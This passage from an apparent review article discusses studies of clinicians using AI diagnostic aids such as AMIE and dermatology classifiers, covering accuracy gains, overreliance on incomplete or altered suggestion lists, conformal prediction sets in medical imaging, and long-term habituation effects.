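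*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty internists each listed up to ten diagnoses for every case they received, then revised the list with help. For each case, one doctor used search engines and reference works, and another could also question AMIE, a Google language model adapted for medicine. The suggested opening question was a request for AMIE's ten most likely diagnoses.

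The table shows agreement with dermatologists in the first two rows and accuracy in the others.

| Task | Clinicians unaided | Clinicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, primary-care doctors | 48% | 58% | 63% |
| Skin conditions, nurse practitioners | 46% | 58% | 63% |
| Pigmented lesions, mostly dermatologists | 64% | 77% | about 78% |
| Difficult cases, right diagnosis listed first | 16% | 25% | 29% |
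| Difficult cases, right diagnosis anywhere in the list | 34% | 52% | 59% |

Clinicians improved in every row, by 9 to 18 points, but never did better than the model alone. Tschandl and colleagues write in their summary that physicians with AI support did better than either the AI or physicians alone. Their figures support this for groups, but not for individuals. Combining several people's pooled answers with the network's probabilities gave 81.0% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the network alone and 73.7% for the pooled answers alone.

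The internists' results with AMIE look weaker when compared with those of doctors who used only search and reference works. The search group put the right diagnosis first in 24% of cases, almost as often as the AMIE group, and included it anywhere on their lists in 45%. But the AMIE group had, by chance, started from a lower level. Judging from the published counts, its unaided lists contained the right diagnosis in about 31% of cases, against 36% for the search group. The share of lists containing the right diagnosis therefore rose by about 21 percentage points with AMIE and 8 with search.

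Google built AMIE on PaLM 2, the same outdated language model that planned the robot's actions in the main KnowNo experiments. A current model would probably list the right diagnosis more often, but these results don't show how many of the additional correct diagnoses doctors would accept.

The skin-condition tool helped clinicians with patients of every racial and ethnic group, by 8 to 15 points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement grew slightly, from 5.3 to 6.6 points for doctors and from 5.2 to 6.0 for nurse practitioners.

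### Displays and experience

Two of the displays that Tschandl and colleagues tested did not improve accuracy. One gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant, which may help a doctor decide on a biopsy but can't distinguish one cancer from another. The other showed similar images with known diagnoses. People averaged 16.5 seconds per case with this display, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and they looked at fewer of the images as the study went on. The fourth display improved accuracy by showing how often 511 earlier participants had chosen each diagnosis.

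No group saw only the network's top answer, or a list without probabilities, so the study can't show how much the list itself contributed. But the participants' behaviour resembled lenient use of a short set. When they changed a diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the network's top answer, and the differing diagnoses they kept were usually ranked second or third by the network.

The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the display, while experts changed 14.7%. Experts gained about 13 points on cases where they were unsure of their first answer, judged by how long they took to answer, and nothing where they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI. A trial with online participants of similar ability could not have shown this pattern. Average gains among novices may therefore overstate how much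 a list would help a specialist.

### When the list misleads

The same researchers showed 155 participants some cases in which they had altered the probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis. The display normally produced a median gain of 9.5 points, but a median loss of 6.3 points when the probabilities were altered. Participants at every level of experience were vulnerable, even though the right diagnosis was still on the screen.

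*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when the right answer is missing from the list. Its 18 participants marked medical terms in hospital notes and matched each term to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. The paper calls the participants clinicians, but 14 were still medical students. One group had only a search function, and another also saw ten suggested labels for each term. These suggestions had no coverage guarantee, but they included a correct label 83% of the time.

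People who were shown suggestions searched further in 17% of cases when one of the suggestions was right and in 85% of cases when none was. So they could often tell when to look beyond the list, which the trials with online participants did not establish. The terms probably helped, because an obscure abbreviation is an obvious thing to look up.

A third group saw the same suggestions, but the researchers had removed the correct label for some terms that the system normally handled well. These participants searched beyond the suggestions in only 73% of such cases. They marked the term and found its correct label 53% of the time, compared with 76% in the other two groups. On these terms, participants did much worse with an incomplete list than with no list. A coverage guarantee holds only on average, so it would not prevent such misses on cases where a professional has learned to trust the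 system.

In a later stage, Levy and colleagues had the system fill in a single label for many terms in advance. The median participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels. Participants also became less thorough with the terms the system had left blank, marking 58% of them, compared with 74% for people without pre-filled labels. In the exit survey, all participants said the pre-filled labels had made the remaining terms easier to mark. Flags showing low or high confidence made no noticeable difference.

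Participants varied widely in how often they accepted wrong labels, and this was not related to their skill. One participant who had earlier been less accurate than average accepted 8% of them, while another who had been more accurate than average accepted 58%. This stage did not directly compare one suggestion with several, because it used different notes and everyone could still see the lists of ten.

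Professionals can also stick to their own answers. McDuff and colleagues report that the internists tended to keep the diagnoses they had listed before using AMIE, and suspect that asking for an unaided list first strengthened this tendency. Berger and colleagues found the same reluctance to switch in their pooled studies of AI advice. Reversing the order also carries a risk, because doctors who see the model's list first may fix on that instead.

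### Conformal sets tested without professionals

Searches of arXiv and PubMed for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which doctors, pathologists or other professionals made decisions using true conformal sets. Most of the medical work tests the sets on stored data. For example, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that in four cancer-classification tasks, conformal sets contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong. One breast-cancer set contained labels that differed on HER2, a protein that determines which drugs are suitable. The paper argues that a doctor would see from this set that the patient needed more tests before treatment.

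That benefit is plausible, but the 79.7% doesn't measure it. Sets that listed every label would contain the right one in 100% of those cases but give the doctor no information. A doctor might also waste tests on the unlikely labels that Hagos and colleagues often found in sets alongside the true one.

Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026), in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, built a prototype for doctors treating advanced lung cancer. It predicts whether a patient's tumour will respond to treatment, giving a set of answers meant to contain the correct one 80% of the time. When the evidence is unclear, the set contains both answers and the system flags the patient for further investigation. They did not set out to test the prototype with doctors.

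The study had only 27 patients with a known outcome, so its coverage figures are very uncertain. Its best model before treatment gave a single answer for 89% of them. If no sets were empty and coverage were exactly 80%, the earlier formula for two possible answers gives an error rate of about 0.20/0.89 = 22% among the single answers. Predicting that every patient would respond would have been wrong for 33% of patients. A doctor deciding whether to stop a cancer drug would need to know that the single answers had an error rate this high.

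Other researchers have used conformal prediction to map where software's outline of a structure on a scan is uncertain. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* presents these maps as a way to discourage passive acceptance of AI outlines, but notes that nobody has validated the method in clinical practice.

### Ruling conditions in or out

For *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) interviewed four clinicians about how AI could fit into their work. The researchers thought conformal sets would suit two situations that came up in the interviews, although the clinicians had not proposed sets themselves.

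When doctors suspect a stroke, they order a CT scan to rule out bleeding in the brain, because the drug that dissolves clots would make bleeding worse. If the prediction set doesn't include bleeding, the doctor could treat the clot. In an emergency department, staff want to discharge healthy patients quickly and find those with serious conditions. They would give urgent attention to a patient whose prediction set contained a critical condition.

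For the stroke decision, the hospital would need a separate cut-off for bleeding, because even with good average coverage, most of the missed diagnoses could be in patients with bleeding. To require 99% coverage for these patients, the hospital would need at least 99 past patients who had bleeding, and the sets would include bleeding for more patients who don't have it.

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) shows that certifying a low rate of severe errors can require more data than researchers have. Its method builds prediction sets around severe errors and checks whether there is enough evidence to certify a limit on their rate. It certified a 5% limit in two of three medical imaging settings and a 1% limit in none. Even with no observed errors, the 1% limit would have required more severe cases than the researchers had. For a single claim, 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5% requires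 59 cases without an error, and below 1% requires 299. Testing several claims at once requires more.

Lu and colleagues tested their two uses on photographs of 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant, but no clinicians took part. With a 90% target, the methods they compared performed about equally well. Giving each skin type its own cut-off barely reduced the differences in coverage but nearly tripled the differences in set length. Cresswell and colleagues later found that this conflict between equal coverage and equal set length matters for people's decisions.

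The interviews also suggest that clinicians may not want long sets. One radiologist asked for a few confidence levels, such as "highly confident" and "uncertain", instead of percentages. Two of the four clinicians suggested that the system should sometimes withhold low-confidence predictions, which would be closer to deferral.

### Knowledge, time and responsibility

Professionals often have information that the model lacks, but this doesn't guarantee that they will do better. In the study of difficult cases, the internists saw scans and tables of laboratory results, while AMIE received only the text, yet AMIE was more accurate. However, those cases came with a complete written history, prepared so that a specialist could work out the answer. The study did not test whether a list helps a doctor decide what to ask and what to examine at a first appointment.

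It also leaves out some of the time that using a list would take. Doctors took just over seven minutes to revise their diagnoses with either AMIE or search alone, but AMIE already had the case description, which a doctor in practice would first have to write. The medical annotators only had to highlight a term, and suggestions cut their median time to find a label from six seconds to three. When none of the suggestions was right, they took about ten seconds, the same as people who labeled those terms without suggestions.

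Hullman and colleagues point out that a doctor may reasonably investigate a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely. A list that named a dangerous disease could therefore improve care without changing the diagnosis, but it could also lead to unnecessary procedures. Jain and Bui report that their tool did not make clinicians more likely to recommend biopsies or referrals.

In a smaller test by Tschandl and colleagues, 11 doctors reconsidered lesions they had examined in person, this time with the network's probabilities. They changed 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions from removal to monitoring, with no increase in such changes for malignant ones. But the test included only lesions that surgeons had removed, so it could not show how often the probabilities would lead doctors to remove harmless lesions they had left in place.

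None of these studies measured the effect of liability. McDuff and colleagues say that responsibility for diagnosis and treatment stays with the clinician, but they paid the internists no bonus for accuracy, and no patient's care depended on the answers. In practice, a doctor might hesitate to dismiss a serious disease that the system had recorded, and might order a test mainly to protect against a complaint. A doctor might also feel safer following the list than departing from it.

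### Effects of repeated use

A system's effect on a clinician can change over years of use. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects. The immediate effect compares clinicians getting help for the first time with clinicians who have never had it. The habituation effect compares clinicians who have had help all along with those getting it for the first time. The global effect is the sum of these two and compares constant help with none. The skilling effect compares clinicians who have just lost the help with those who never had it.

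In an invented example, dermatologists are right 60% of the time before they have had any help, 70% when they first receive it and 66% after months of use. If the system then fails for a day, they are right 57% of the time. The immediate effect is 10 points (70 − 60), the habituation effect is −4 (66 − 70), the global effect is 6 (66 − 60) and the skilling effect is −3 (57 − 60). A short trial would measure only the immediate effect, not the later decline or the loss of skill.

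Many trials, including the Google skin study, randomise individual cases, so each clinician works sometimes with help and sometimes without. But experience with the tool can also change how clinicians perform on the unaided cases. If the dermatologists in the example were as accustomed to the tool as they would be after months of use, such a trial would compare 66% with the tool to 57% without it and report a gain of 9 points, when the gain over never having the tool is 6.

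Wang and Baiocchi recommend a design in which some clinicians always have help, some never do, some start getting it at different times, and others stop getting it at different times. This lets researchers estimate all four effects without that bias. If they want only the global effect, assigning each clinician to constant help or none can give a more precise estimate with the same number of people.

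AI can also improve doctors' own skills. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their network gave unusual weight to the surrounding skin when it identified actinic keratoses, which result from sun damage. They taught 189 medical students to look for sun damage around the lesion, and the students' recognition of actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3% without AI assistance. But these students were deliberately taught, and doctors may learn much less from just seeing a list of diagnoses.

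Wang and Baiocchi's design assumes that the algorithm makes a single recommendation and doesn't change during the trial, although they expect the same ideas to apply more widely. Trials of conformal sets would need particular care with the second assumption. If a hospital recalibrated its sets halfway through, their length and coverage could change just as doctors had learned what to expect, and researchers could mistake the effect of the new cut-off for an effect of habit.
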